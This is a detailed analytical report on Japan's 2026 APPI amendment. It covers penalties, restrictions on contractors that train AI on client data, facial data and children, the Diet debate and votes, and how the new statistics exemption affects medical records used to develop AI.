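Uga calls making orders easier to issue a major advance but would have gone further. Information leaked online is hard to erase completely, so he sees no need to make a recommendation the normal first step. The Commission could still give informal advice where that was enough. He also thinks the act could have let the Commission issue orders, not just requests, to companies whose services help serious violations continue.

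### Criminal penalties and wrongful acquisition

Providing or misusing a personal information database for improper gain was already a crime. This offence has no 1,000-person threshold, so prosecutors might use it against the seller of the 900 records. The amendment extends it to people who act to harm someone, such as an employee who leaks a customer list out of revenge.

The old maximum penalty for a private business was one year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. Watanabe has given two different figures for the new maximum. In April, he and his colleagues wrote that it was three years or 5 million yen, but in July, after promulgation, he wrote that it was two years or 1 million yen. The Diet did not change the bill in between, so one of these must be wrong. Either way, the maximum has at least doubled.

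The amendment also creates an offence of wrongful acquisition in Article 180. It covers obtaining personal information through deception, violence, threats or interference with the holder's control over it, with intent to make an improper gain or harm someone. Previously, the law usually applied only after the person had passed on or misused the information. The commentaries give the same maximum fine, 1 million yen, but different prison terms, one year in April and two years in July.

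According to Watanabe and colleagues, interference with the holder's control could include bypassing access restrictions or exploiting a security flaw. A developer acting for improper gain would therefore risk prosecution if its crawler broke into a members-only site. The statistics exemption would not apply, because the collection rule covers only public information.

Prosecutors can charge this offence without waiting for someone to disobey an order, which Uga welcomes. But he says criminal penalties for breaking administrative rules hardly work in practice, because police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crimes, so he and others had hoped administrative fines would be the real deterrent.

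### Contractors that train on their clients' data

The new Article 30-3 bans contractors from using data beyond what their work for the client requires, with only narrow exceptions, such as a legal obligation or disaster relief. Watanabe and colleagues explain that providers of cloud software, outsourced office work and AI development now hold large amounts of client data, and some had used it for their own analysis, training or new products.

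Suppose a company runs customer-service chatbots for a bank, a clinic and a travel agency, and wants to train its next general model on all the conversations, including customers' account problems, symptoms and passport numbers. Watanabe says that doing so would violate Article 30-3. He says the company would also violate it by using one client's data to train a model for another client or to develop a new service. He warns that "improving our service" does not justify every use, and says contracts should list the banned uses in detail.

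A contractor may train a model when that is the work the client ordered. The bank can hire the company to train a model on the bank's own conversations so that it answers the bank's customers better. It is less clear whether the company may later sell the finished model to another bank. Article 30-3 restricts the handling of personal information, and the model might not contain any. But Watanabe thinks a contractor that builds up client data in its own analytical models may in effect be receiving the data as a third party. The contract should therefore specify who keeps the model and whether the contractor may reuse it.

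The bank's permission probably would not be enough, since the bank would still need its customers' consent or a valid exception. The statistics exemption could apply if the bank and the company met its conditions. Chatbot companies that now rely on a clause in their terms of service would then have to publicly announce whose data they train on.

Violating Article 30-3 does not by itself lead to an administrative fine, because it is not one of the four listed violations. The Commission could order the chatbot company to stop, but could fine someone only if the arrangement also amounted to a listed violation, such as unlawful sharing. The client might then be at risk too, since it provided the data. A client that let the contractor train on its data in return for a lower price has arguably received something of value.

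The rules become lighter for contractors that follow instructions mechanically, for example by typing in data from forms, printing letters or scanning documents. Under Article 58-2, some of the act's duties do not apply to them if the contract specifies how they must handle the data and they comply. The contract must also require them to report leaks to the client, and a confidentiality clause alone is not enough. Watanabe doubts that a generative AI provider could qualify if it used customers' inputs or conversation logs to improve its models, because it would be making its own decisions about the data.

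The amendment has no special transitional rules for existing contracts. Once these articles take effect, a ten-year cloud contract signed in 2024 will have to meet them too, so Watanabe advises companies to start with their longest contracts.

### Facial data, children and list brokers

The stricter rules on biometric data mainly concern facial feature data, which software extracts from a face to recognise the person. Companies can easily collect this data without people noticing, and a face is hard to change after a leak. The rules do not cover ordinary photographs or cameras that only measure how crowded a station is. A company that uses facial recognition must tell people who it is, why it uses the data, which physical features it records and how to make a request. A sign that reads "facial recognition in use" is too vague.

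Members of the Diet pointed out that when someone demands that a company stop using their facial data, the company may have to scan their face again to find the data to delete. The government replied that the company may do this temporarily, but only to delete the data.

For children under 16, companies must generally get consent from a parent or other legal representative and send any required notices to that person. Both the company and the representative must prioritize the child's best interests. An exception covers companies that reasonably did not know the child's age. Checking ages creates a privacy problem because a service might ask every user for an identity document. The government promised guidelines on suitable methods.

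Some opposition members worried that an abusive parent could consent for a child. The government answered that parents keep this power unless a court removes or suspends their parental authority. Uga wants the Commission's rules to deal with such conflicts and notes that some local governments used to require the child's consent as well. Parents cannot veto training under the statistics exemption, because it removes the need for consent.

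List brokers sell names and contact details, often under the opt-out provision. They will have to check each buyer's name, address, representative and purpose before a sale, and record the purpose. Buyers who lie face a penalty of up to 100,000 yen, which may be small compared with what a list is worth to a fraud ring. Brokers also cannot sell facial data under the opt-out provision.

A list of telephone numbers without names can be just as useful to fraudsters. The amendment therefore creates a category for personally referable information that someone could use to contact a person, such as a telephone number, an email address or possibly a cookie identifier. Companies may not obtain this information by deception or use it in ways likely to encourage illegal or improper acts. Violating these rules can lead to an administrative fine only if the data also counts as personal information. Uga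 would also have required companies to keep such data secure.

### Are the fines strong enough?

Opposition members in both houses called the fines too low and too narrow. According to Watanabe, the government replied that it had to make a "small start" because the APPI had never had administrative fines. It will reconsider the amounts and conditions in a review, probably in 2031, three years after the amendment takes effect. It plans to look at figures such as the number of notices published under the exemption and the number of orders issued, which will show how active the Commission has been but not how many violations it missed.

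Uga thinks the low amounts weaken deterrence. The EU and China set maximum fines partly as a share of turnover, and companies have to plan for the worst case even though regulators there often impose much less. Japan's fine is easier to predict because a company that knows what it will earn from a violation can roughly work out the fine it could face.

The sharpest criticism came from the Japanese Communist Party, which objected in the upper house that a breach of the security duty in Article 23 cannot lead to a fine, even though most serious leaks come from poor security. The government answered that such breaches range from deliberate misconduct to simple mistakes, and that fining them all would be disproportionate. It also said it would be difficult to base a fine on the money a company saved by neglecting security.

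The first reason is not very convincing, because the act already excludes cases of minor harm and companies that took reasonable care. The second is a real difficulty only because the government chose to base the fine on gain. As a result, Uga writes, a company could spend far too little on security, undercut its competitors, leak its customers' data and keep the money it saved. He expects companies that pay for proper security to find this unfair.

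The gap matters for the statistics exemption because an AI company may hold named records from many organisations while it trains a model. The Commission can fine the company for selling those records, but if the company leaves them on an unprotected server and criminals copy them, the Commission can issue an order but not a fine.

Critics also objected to the decision to drop collective lawsuits, and the government replied that it would keep studying them.

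Uga regrets the decision and considers businesses' fear of excessive litigation unfounded. Under existing law, approved consumer groups bring about five injunction cases a year and about one case a year to establish that a company owes money to many consumers. Businesses also predicted a surge in lawsuits when the 2015 amendment let people enforce their APPI rights in court, but no surge followed.

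Uga adds that the Commission has only about 240 staff and cannot catch every violation, so private lawsuits would have helped. His figures are good evidence against the businesses' fear, but they also suggest that collective lawsuits might not have added much enforcement. Uga himself notes that people now worry more that the consumer system is underused than that it is abused.

The government plans to deliver payment orders to companies abroad through Japanese consulates and to collect unpaid fines from their assets in Japan. It admitted that collection would be very difficult if a company had no assets there. This matters most for foreign developers that crawl Japanese websites but have no office or customer payments in Japan that could be seized. When a Japanese business supplies unpublished records to a foreign company, the Commission can at least act against the supplier, which has to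 monitor the recipient and could be fined for sharing the data carelessly.

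## Parliament's debate and votes, May to July 2026

The Diet debated the bill for two months and passed it without amendment. The main dispute in both houses was whether hospitals and companies could hand over unpublished medical and criminal records, with names attached, without asking the people concerned. The government said on 12 May that they could. Opposition parties later tried to remove sensitive personal information from the exemption altogether, but they lost the vote and got a non-binding resolution instead.

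### The admission of 12 May

The lower house sent the bill to its special committee on regional revitalisation, children's policy and the digital society. The bill's main critics there belonged to the Centrist Reform Alliance, a party formed earlier in the year by lower house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito. According to Watanabe, an Alliance member feared that "raw" medical histories, including names and addresses, could go to ministries, local governments, companies and even sole traders without the patients' consent.

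The government confirmed that they could, provided the recipient used them only for statistical processing. The exemption covers all sensitive personal information on the same terms, so it also applies to criminal records. For example, a staffing agency that keeps background checks on the people it places could give those checks to a developer studying whether people with convictions stay longer in their jobs. The agency could not use the exemption to help an employer screen a particular applicant.

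Members of the Alliance repeatedly asked for a rule requiring providers to remove names and addresses from medical histories first. The minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, refused. He accepted that removal is easy in structured data, such as a billing table with a column for names. But much data is unstructured, like doctors' notes, and he said a uniform duty to remove names beforehand would burden hospitals and other providers too heavily.

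That is a fair objection to a duty covering every document, but not to one covering tables. The bill could have required providers to strip names from structured data and make reasonable efforts to remove them from other data. The government instead interpreted a condition already in the bill as requiring something close to this.

### How much the "necessary" condition protects

The sharing rule requires that the recipient need the information, so providers may not send names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to delete. Watanabe concludes that providers have a legal duty to remove such items, although this duty is not explicit in any article. The government also planned to use the Commission's rules to make recipients delete items they turn out not to need.

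A hospital might want to send a developer the test results of 20,000 patients and 300,000 pages of notes. The developer is studying how a disease progresses and doesn't need names. The hospital must delete the name column from the table of results, which takes a few seconds. It might use software to find and mask names in the notes. If each page contains one name and the software catches 99% of them, 3,000 names remain. The hospital has probably still met the condition, because finding the rest by hand would not be easy.

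So the condition protects people fairly well in tables and much less in free text, which often holds the most intimate details. It has other limits too:

- The provider and the recipient judge for themselves what is necessary, and nobody has to check their judgement before the transfer.
- Some projects do need identifiers, for example to follow patients from one hospital to another.
- Deleting a name does not always hide the person. A rare disease, a date of admission and a small town may be enough for a neighbour to recognise someone.

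The condition's strictness will depend on what counts as "easy". Members of both houses discussed software that detects and masks personal details, which keeps improving. If the guidelines treat a cheap masking tool as an easy way to delete names, hospitals will have to use one on their notes as well. If they mention only columns in a table, the condition will add little to what a careful hospital would do anyway.

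The two sides disagreed less about how to treat names than about whether to put the requirements in the act or leave them to rules and guidelines. A member of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed guidelines for each sector, sorting by the provider, deletion by the recipient, and encouragement of privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what an analysis exposes about individuals. The Alliance wanted providers to pseudonymise medical records as a general rule and also wanted these technologies to be widely used. The government repeatedly indicated that the rules and guidelines would take this approach. But the Commission can change a guideline without the Diet's approval, and a patient whose name stays in the data has a much weaker case under a guideline than under an article of the act.

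### The lower house votes

The committee heard expert witnesses on 14 May. Their testimony included a warning that training a model does not anonymise its training data, and witnesses in the upper house repeated this warning in June.

On 21 May the committee approved the bill in a standing vote. The LDP, its coalition partner the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai voted in favour. According to Watanabe, all four supported wider use of data but wanted clear rules and effective enforcement. The Alliance voted against the bill because of the medical records, but supported the companion bill on government data. Sanseito, a nationalist party, opposed both bills, citing digital sovereignty and economic security.

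The full lower house passed the bill on 26 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*, published that day, presented the bill as a way to fine businesses that repeatedly break the law and did not mention the disputed exemption. However, the Commission can fine a business for a first offence.

Critics continued to object after they had lost the vote. In the lower house's cabinet committee on 27 May, Akira Nagatsuma of the Alliance accused Matsumoto of doing whatever businesses told him, and questioned his fitness as the minister responsible for the Commission. The magazine *FACTA* (2026) reported the exchange in an article headed 「個情法」改悪 ("The privacy law changed for the worse"). It predicted that people would be judged and discriminated against on the basis of data, and complained that such an important change had gone ahead almost out of public view.

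The complaint has some merit. The 2024 public consultation took place before the Commission had worked out the exemption, and the comments it summarised on the detailed proposal in 2025 came from a small group of experts and organisations.

### Profiling and foreign companies in the upper house

The upper house took up the bill in plenary session on 12 June. Its special committee on the digital society and AI began questions on 17 June, heard witnesses on 19 June and resumed questions on 24 June.

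The Constitutional Democratic Party, which has its own members in the upper house, was among the main critics. In a briefing on 13 June, the office of its member Ryo Koriyama (郡山りょう事務所, 2026) said the act's protections had grown steadily stronger and warned that the bill could tilt the system towards sharing data without the person's involvement. The history is more mixed, since the Diet created the category of anonymised information in 2015 partly so that companies could share data without consent. But no earlier amendment let companies share unpublished, named medical records for commercial AI development.

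**Profiling.** Members of both houses raised the lack of rules on profiling, which the Commission had put off in 2025. The Alliance in the lower house, and members including the Democratic Party for the People in the upper house, gave the example of a system that links parents' income to their children's school results and so leads to discrimination against some children. The government answered that the existing ban on improper use could cover developing or using AI that encourages illegal discrimination. It also pointed out that scoring individuals is not statistical processing, so the exemption does not cover it.

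Both answers are correct, but they leave many cases uncovered. A tutoring company might use its own customers' records to predict which children will do badly and quietly stop offering them places on its best courses. This could be unfair without being illegal discrimination. Because the company didn't obtain the records under the exemption, the ban on individual scores wouldn't apply either. The critics wanted a rule on profiling itself, whatever the source of the data, but the bill doesn't include one.

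**Foreign companies.** Matsumoto had argued that Japan could become an "AI colony" without the reform, but some members feared that the reform would make it a "digital colony". The Democratic Party for the People in the lower house and Sanseito in the upper house were among those who asked about companies with links to foreign intelligence services. Members also asked whether Japan needed a law like the one in the United States that requires agents of foreign governments to register.

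The government relied mainly on the bill's existing safeguards for foreign recipients. It said it did not plan, at this stage, to require reciprocity, which would mean refusing data to companies from countries that do not give Japanese companies the same access. Such a rule might have kept some hospital and government records from those companies, but it would have done little to protect public web pages, which a company can copy from anywhere.

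The Democratic Party for the People voted for the bill despite these worries, and Sanseito voted against it.

### Opposition outside the Diet

While the upper house was debating the amendment, some people tried to get local assemblies to object. These assemblies can send formal opinions to the national government, which does not have to act on them.

A petition in Tottori called on the prefectural assembly to oppose the bill and, if it passed, to demand a return to the old rules. The assembly rejected the petition on 29 June. The committee responsible reasoned that companies could use the data only for statistics, that recipients would have strict security duties, that the law banned other uses and onward sharing, and that the Commission would supervise them. These conditions are real, but they govern what happens after a transfer and do not address objections to the transfer itself.

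Two members of the city council in Shiroi, near Tokyo, proposed a draft opinion on 2 July asking that companies always obtain consent before sharing personal information. They feared leaks to *tokuryu*, loose crime groups whose members often do not know one another, and noted that nobody can erase leaked information. They also wrote that companies could hand over "all" personal information for AI development, from mobile phone numbers to criminal records. That overstates the bill, because the "necessary" condition rules some of this out. The fear of leaks is harder to dismiss, since the Commission cannot fine a developer merely for poor security.

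The next day, four members of Otsu city council proposed an opinion calling on the government to scrap the bill. They traced the bill to requests that eight business groups, including Keidanren, had sent to the Commission in April 2024. The groups had asked for looser consent rules, lighter duties to report leaks, and no fines or collective lawsuits. The final bill is quite similar to these requests, but the Commission kept fines in a narrow form.

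### The amendment on sensitive data

On 8 July the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze, a small group of members from Okinawa, proposed amending the government's bill to exclude sensitive personal information from the exemption. The upper house committee rejected the amendment and then approved the bill.

The amendment would have settled the dispute over named medical and criminal records. The three retailers could still have pooled their purchase histories, since shopping records are not usually sensitive. A hospital would have needed consent, or another exception, to give its patients' records to a developer.

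But it would also have left the other half of the exemption, the collection rule, with nothing to cover, because that rule applies only to sensitive information that is already public. A developer that copied the post about the neighbour's chemotherapy would again have needed the neighbour's consent. Uga, the administrative law scholar, considers this problem a main reason for the exemption, and adds that the most conscientious companies are the ones that hold back.

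A narrower amendment could have avoided this. The Diet could have left the collection rule alone and either excluded only unpublished sensitive data from sharing or required providers to pseudonymise it first, as the Alliance had suggested for medical records. That would have met the strongest objection while still letting developers crawl the web. But pseudonymisation would have made it harder to do medical research that follows the same patient across several hospitals.

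The full upper house passed the bill on 10 July. The table lists the main parties on each side.

| Vote | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Lower house committee, 21 May | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
| Lower house, 26 May | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
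| Upper house committee, 8 July | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party, Okinawa no Kaze |
| Upper house, 10 July | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party, Reiwa Shinsengumi, Okinawa no Kaze, Social Democratic Party |

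Watanabe's chronology, which draws on the Diet's records, gives the results only as majorities. Upper house members voted by pressing buttons at their seats. Jiji Press reports that the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists argued that the government had not dispelled concerns about harm to the public.

The Communist Party objected on principle. Its member Mikishi Daimon told the committee that the bill would in effect erode the rule that companies need consent to share personal information, the party newspaper *Akahata* reported in 個人情報保護法改定案が可決 (2026). He argued that the constitutional right to privacy gives people a right to control their own information, and that the administration could not simply decide that consent was unnecessary.

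The Diet made that decision, not the administration, although it left the Commission to define which activities qualify. Daimon's larger point, which the Commission had set aside in October 2024, is that if consent is a right, public notices and written agreements between companies cannot replace it, however well they work.

### What the two resolutions ask for

Each committee attached a supplementary resolution of 14 points to the bill. The four parties that voted for the bill sponsored the lower house resolution together with the Alliance, which voted against the bill. Seven groups sponsored the upper house resolution. The two resolutions follow the same order and often share wording, but the upper house committee changed several points that matter for AI.

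| Subject | Lower house, 21 May | Upper house, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of statistical processing | Do not interpret it so narrowly that the exemption shrinks in practice | Interpret it properly, with regard to foreign law, so that AI development is not discouraged and people's rights are protected |
| Preventing identification | Ensure that nobody can identify a person by matching the data with other information | The same, taking account of the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive facts |
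| Public notices | Make them easy for people to find; the Commission should keep track of them and publish information | The same, expressly including foreign companies; the Commission should monitor them and demand reports where needed |
| Sensitive data | Ensure thorough security and supervision of contractors | Make it a priority for the Commission's supervision; revise the medical guidelines and clarify doctors' duty of confidentiality |
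| Profiling | Keep studying regulation, using foreign laws as a guide | The same |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Study suitable incentives | Also research the technologies and promote their use |
| The Commission's resources | Increase staff and budget | The same |

The first row contains the biggest change. The lower house committee worried that officials would read the exemption too narrowly. The upper house committee dropped that warning and asked for a "proper" reading that also protects people's rights. A developer arguing that its project qualifies will prefer to cite the lower house's May resolution, while a patient group will prefer the upper house's July one. The Alliance had put its name to the May resolution even though it opposed the exemption itself.

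The July addition on AI models, in the second row, covers what a finished model might reveal, for example if it could infer a named person's illness from a few facts. Matching data against other records is an older concern, and a company can reduce that risk by removing details before training. Watanabe reads the addition as a reason for companies to test their models' output as well as clean the training data.

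Neither resolution is legally binding. Nobody can sue a company for ignoring one, and a Diet committee cannot give orders to the Commission, whose independence both resolutions mention in their first point. Watanabe still expects the resolutions to strongly influence the Commission's rules and guidelines, and he treats the July version as a complete list of tasks for the regulator. In his view, the Diet left the protection for sensitive data to the resolution and the later rules after refusing to write it into the act.

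That seems right for the specific requests. Officials can easily check whether the Commission has revised the medical guidelines, and the government had already promised guidance on much of the rest. The requests to keep studying profiling and collective lawsuits are weaker, because the Commission could study both until the next review without changing anything.

Under the first point of both resolutions, the Commission should hear from the public and from organisations before it settles the rules, and take proper account of their views. The upper house committee added that it should consult widely. This point may be the most useful to critics, because people who had no say in the Diet's vote could still argue over which activities count as low risk.

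### Reactions to enactment

News agencies mostly presented the new law as a boost for AI. Jiji Press reported that the exemption was meant to make Japan more competitive in the global AI race. *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, cited Japan's Kyodo News and led with companies' use of sensitive information without consent. Like some reports on the April bill, both made the exemption sound wider than it is, by describing it as covering data used solely for statistical analysis and AI development.

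On 11 July, under a headline about opening the way to violations of personal information, *Akahata* stressed that companies could share medical histories under people's real names. The government had admitted this in May. *Akahata* did not mention that sending plainly unnecessary names is illegal.

Jiji Press attributes the 1,000-person threshold for fines to businesses' concern that broader penalties would discourage legitimate uses of data. In a speech on 8 July, Daimon said the government had followed the business world in putting short-term profits ahead of what consumer groups wanted.

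Scholars disagreed about the balance between stricter and looser rules. Uga, whose May interview was published after enactment, thought the bill as a whole sought such a balance and called the exemption the main purpose of its deregulation. His regrets were mainly about enforcement. Harumichi Yuasa (2026), dean of Meiji University's graduate school of governance studies, was more worried about the exemption itself. His September article for the business site Toyo Keizai Online, 「個人情報保護法改正」でAI開発は進むが, had a headline warning that AI development would advance but that using data without consent would raise the risk of privacy violations and crime.

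## Medical records and the exemption

Since May 2018, the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act has let Japanese hospitals hand over patient records without asking for consent, but only through operators that the government has checked. The statistics exemption will add another route without replacing this one. The 2026 amendment also gives hospitals a clearer exception for research and a wider one for public health.

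### The special law for medical data

The Next-Generation act is a special law that replaces the APPI's consent rule for medical research and development. In Cabinet Office slides from August 2026, the process has four steps:

1. A hospital, clinic or local government notifies patients that it plans to supply their records. Patients who object can stop the supply.
2. It sends the other patients' records to an operator that the government has certified.
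3. The operator combines records from many institutions and removes identifying details.
4. A committee reviews each proposed use, and the operator supplies the processed data to a university, drug company or device maker.

To be certified, an operator must show that it has the right experts, sound finances and enough data to be useful. It must monitor its work areas with cameras, use dedicated or equally secure lines, and keep access logs for at least two years. Staff who break confidentiality face criminal penalties. The responsible minister consults the Commission before certifying an operator.

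At first, operators could supply only anonymised data. To anonymise a record, they had to delete unusual values and the names of rare diseases, which are often what a researcher wants to study. The Diet revised the act in 2023, and since April 2024 operators have also been able to supply pseudonymised data, which keeps these details. Recipients of pseudonymised data also need certification and generally may not pass the data on. If a drug regulator wants to check a result, the operator may trace a record back to the patient.

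Cabinet Office figures for the end of July 2026 show three certified operators:

| Operator | People covered | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Life Data Initiative | 3.71 million | 68 |
| Japan Medical Association's data body (J-MIMO) | 2.81 million | 52 |
| FAST-HDJ | 0.28 million | 6 |
| **Total** | **6.8 million** | **126** |

The total may count some people twice, because a few hospitals supply more than one operator. Figures from about a year earlier add up to 85 projects and 5.25 million people, so use is growing quickly from a low base. Much of this use is still exploratory, and at least 15 of the Life Data Initiative's 68 projects are feasibility studies. Across all three operators, only five projects are listed as using medical images and only two as using pseudonymised data, although all three operators have been certified for pseudonymised data since December 2024.

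### Is the general law now looser than the special one?

A special law usually relaxes a general rule in return for extra safeguards. In the lower house, a member of the Centrist Reform Alliance said the exemption would reverse this. The exemption lets a company without certification receive identifiable records, which the special law allows only certified operators to receive.

| Point | Special law | Statistics exemption |
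|---|---|---|
| Who can receive identifiable records | Certified operators | Any business or public body that meets the conditions |
| How patients find out | The institution notifies them | Both parties publish a notice |
| Can a patient refuse? | Yes | No |
| Review before use | A committee reviews each project | None required |
| Permitted purpose | Medical research and development | Any qualifying statistical processing |
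| Results | May include processed records of individual patients | Must not be about individuals |

The exemption is stricter about results, but the objection is right about everything that happens before then.

According to Watanabe's newsletter on the Diet's debate, the government answered that the laws have different aims, because the APPI covers every sector and the exemption covers only statistics. It also said that certification would be a barrier to entry and defeat the purpose of promoting data use.

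The first answer does not help much when both laws could cover the same project. A developer that wants a million patient records to study how diabetes progresses could go to a certified operator or, under the exemption, directly to hospitals. If it wants to avoid notifying patients, it has an obvious reason to choose the exemption.

Some evidence supports the second answer. After eight years there are three operators and 168 cooperating institutions, in a country with about 8,000 hospitals and 105,000 clinics. But certification may not be the main cause of this low participation. Hospitals also have to notify patients and prepare records in a usable form, and they may see little benefit in doing so. Certification can also keep companies with poor security from holding named medical histories.

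Yet the government had accepted certification in the companion bill on state-held data. The Diet could have imposed a similar requirement only on companies that receive identifiable medical records.

### Confidentiality and research ethics

A hospital that meets every condition of the exemption does not need consent under the APPI. But its doctors still have a duty of confidentiality, and Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime for a doctor to disclose a patient's secrets without good reason.

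A member of the Alliance asked how the exemption affects the duty of confidentiality. The health ministry answered that the exemption does not automatically make a breach of confidentiality lawful. That depends on whether the disclosure was appropriate in all the circumstances. Following the exemption's conditions, such as the public notice, the written agreement and the ban on other uses, counts in the doctor's favour but is only one factor.

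In Watanabe's account, the ministry does not say how much weight the other factors carry. Presumably it matters how sensitive the records are, whether the project needs names, and what patients stand to gain. A hospital that sends coded blood results for a study of anaemia has a much better case than one that sends named psychiatric notes to a company building a marketing model, even if both have published the right notices.

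The Commission can tell a hospital that a transfer complies with the APPI, but it does not decide whether a doctor has committed a crime under another law. A cautious hospital may therefore refuse to share records even when the exemption clearly applies. In its resolution, the upper house asked for medical guidelines that explain how the exemption relates to doctors' liability under other laws. Hospitals probably need these guidelines more than any other part of the rules.

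Medical research on people must also follow ethics guidelines that the education, health and economy ministries issue jointly. These normally require an ethics committee to review the study, and they set separate rules on informing patients and obtaining consent. A hospital may therefore have to inform patients or let them refuse even if a project needs no consent under the APPI.

The ministries are now revising these guidelines. A task force first met on 30 October 2026, according to the news report *医学研究の倫理指針、「既存の試料・情報」などの定義を見直しへ* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The task force's priorities are the distinction between "new" and "existing" samples and information, and the meaning of "intervention". The distinction matters for AI because developers mostly want scans and notes that hospitals already have.

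The health ministry also has guidelines from September 2024 on using medical data to develop AI. Ochiai writes that they explain the legal basis for each stage of development and how to pseudonymise the data. They predate the exemption, so they will presumably need revision too.

### The wider exceptions for research and public health

Universities could already use personal data for academic research without consent, but it was unclear how far this covered research at hospitals outside universities. The amended Article 16(9) expressly includes hospitals and other institutions whose purpose is to provide medical care. In slides from March 2025, the Commission explained that medical research depends on analysing clinical cases and that hospitals already do a great deal of it. It expected clinics to qualify too.

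This change may matter more to many hospitals than the statistics exemption. A regional hospital comparing two cancer treatments will be able to use the research exception without publishing the notices that the statistics exemption requires. It can also produce results about individual patients if the research does not unjustly infringe their rights.

Companies gain less because, according to Watanabe, they can benefit mainly by doing research jointly with a qualifying institution. Calling a sales or product development project "research" is not enough. But research need only be part of the purpose, so a real joint study that also leads to a product might qualify. The difficult cases will be those where the hospital supplies the data and the company does nearly all the work.

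The amendment also relaxes the public health exception. At present, an organisation can rely on it only if the use is particularly necessary for public health and consent is difficult to obtain. Under the new wording, an organisation can also rely on it if there are reasonable grounds for not asking for consent. The Commission's example is a project that removes names and binds the recipient to confidentiality, so that patients are unlikely to suffer unjust harm.

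Suppose a health authority wants hospital records to learn why a new infection is more dangerous for some people. The hospitals have patients' phone numbers, so they might struggle to argue that consent is "difficult" to obtain. They could argue more easily that calling 50,000 people would delay the study and that those who answered would not be typical. Ochiai expects the new ground to help with pandemics and large studies of this kind. A similar change applies to the exception for protecting someone's life or health.

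The public health exception gives hospitals a reason to remove names, because doing so helps to justify going ahead without consent. The statistics exemption gives them less reason to do so. "Reasonable grounds" is a vague test, and an organisation that applies it wrongly will have shared the data unlawfully. Watanabe advises organisations to record why they thought an exception applied.

### A hospital asked for pancreatic scans

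Suppose an AI company asks a regional hospital for 6,000 abdominal scans of 2,000 patients, some of whom later developed pancreatic cancer. The company wants to train a model that marks suspicious scans for a doctor to examine, and then sell it to other hospitals. No official ruling covers this case, although it resembles the pancreatic example that the minister gave the Diet.

The hospital first has to work out what the company needs:

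| Field | Needed? |
|---|---|
| The scans | Yes |
| Whether and when each patient developed cancer | Yes, because the model learns from the comparison |
| Age and sex | Probably, since the risk varies with both |
| Dates of the scans | Usually only the time between them |
| Patient number | Only to link one person's scans, and a random code would do |
| Name, address and full date of birth | No |
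| Doctors' written reports | Perhaps, if they show where a tumour is |

Medical image files usually carry a hidden header with the patient's name and number. Software can delete these from all 6,000 files, so leaving them in would probably break the rule against sending names that are easy to delete. Names in the image itself or in the middle of a doctor's report are harder to find. The hospital could avoid part of the problem by sending a label such as "tumour" or "no tumour" instead of the full report.

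Even after this, the hospital can probably still match the scans to its own files, so it needs consent or another legal route.

| Route | When | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Now | The hospital may not be able to reach many of the patients |
| Entrustment | Now | The company would be building a product for its own business |
| Certified operator | Now | Patients must receive notice, and few projects have used images |
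| Joint research | Clearer for this hospital after the amendment takes effect | The company and the hospital must really do research together |
| Public health exception | Wider after the amendment takes effect | A product for sale may not be necessary enough for public health |
| Statistics exemption | By July 2028 | A model that assesses patients may not count as statistical processing |

Pancreatic cancer kills most patients within a few years. The APPI protects information about living people, so its consent rule does not generally apply to the scans of patients who have died, though the hospital still has ethical duties towards them and their families. The special law does cover the dead, except those who died before receiving notice, according to Cabinet Office papers from 31 August 2026.

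If 1,200 of the 2,000 patients died before the hospital sent its notices, a certified operator could use at most 800 patients' scans. Most of the missing scans would come from people with cancer, and the remaining cancer patients would be those who had lived longest. A model trained on the remaining scans might be worse at finding the most aggressive tumours. This is a serious defect in the special law, and a better argument for another route than the government's general point about barriers to entry.

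Once the amendment is in force, joint research looks like the most promising route for this hospital, provided its own doctors help design and test the model. The ethics committee would review the project before any scans left the hospital. If the company only wanted the files, it would have to rely on the exemption or go to a certified operator.

Whether the exemption covers the training depends on whether it extends to models built to judge individuals, which is unsettled. In his commentary on the promulgated act, Watanabe puts hiring scores outside the exemption in principle, but says an AI system that shows people their own health risk needs careful examination. That suggests he sees medical predictions as more borderline.

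Doctors would still have to consider confidentiality, but they would have a fairly strong case for sharing the scans, which are coded, carry no names and would serve a clear medical purpose. The company might also need to show a regulator how it tested the model before selling it as a medical device. The special law lets an operator trace pseudonymised records for some checks of this kind. A hospital using the exemption should therefore consider keeping the key that links codes to patients, without giving it to the company.

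### What doctors, patients and developers want

Medical bodies, patient groups and industry have seats on a Cabinet Office panel that has discussed health data since September 2025. According to a summary of its first five meetings, which does not name the speakers, one speaker argued that Japan should replace consent with a strict review of each use. The speaker said that a secure place to analyse data, clear bans and tougher penalties could protect patients better than consent does and save hospitals work. Another wanted the panel to weigh benefits and risks for families and society as well as for individuals.

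Workload is a common worry. A panel paper from April 2026 includes the view that busy clinicians usually work with companies on existing data and will not use a system that ignores this. Others wanted computers to record and supply the data automatically. Another proposal was to oblige hospitals in principle to supply it. That would go well beyond the exemption, which always allows a hospital to refuse.

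The Japan Medical Association has a member on the panel, and one of its vice-presidents heads J-MIMO, the second-largest certified operator. The association therefore has a practical interest in the certified route as well as a professional interest in confidentiality. The Commission's anonymous digest of the 2025 comments does not show the association's view of the exemption.

Patient groups are not simply opposed to the use of health data without consent. On 11 March 2026 a government working group held a hearing on which health data should be available to organisations without consent, and for what purposes. The Cabinet Office's minutes, 内閣府's *健康・医療・介護ワーキング・グループ（第10回） 議事録* (2026), list the national federation of cancer patient groups and another patient organisation as attendees, alongside drug makers and Keidanren.

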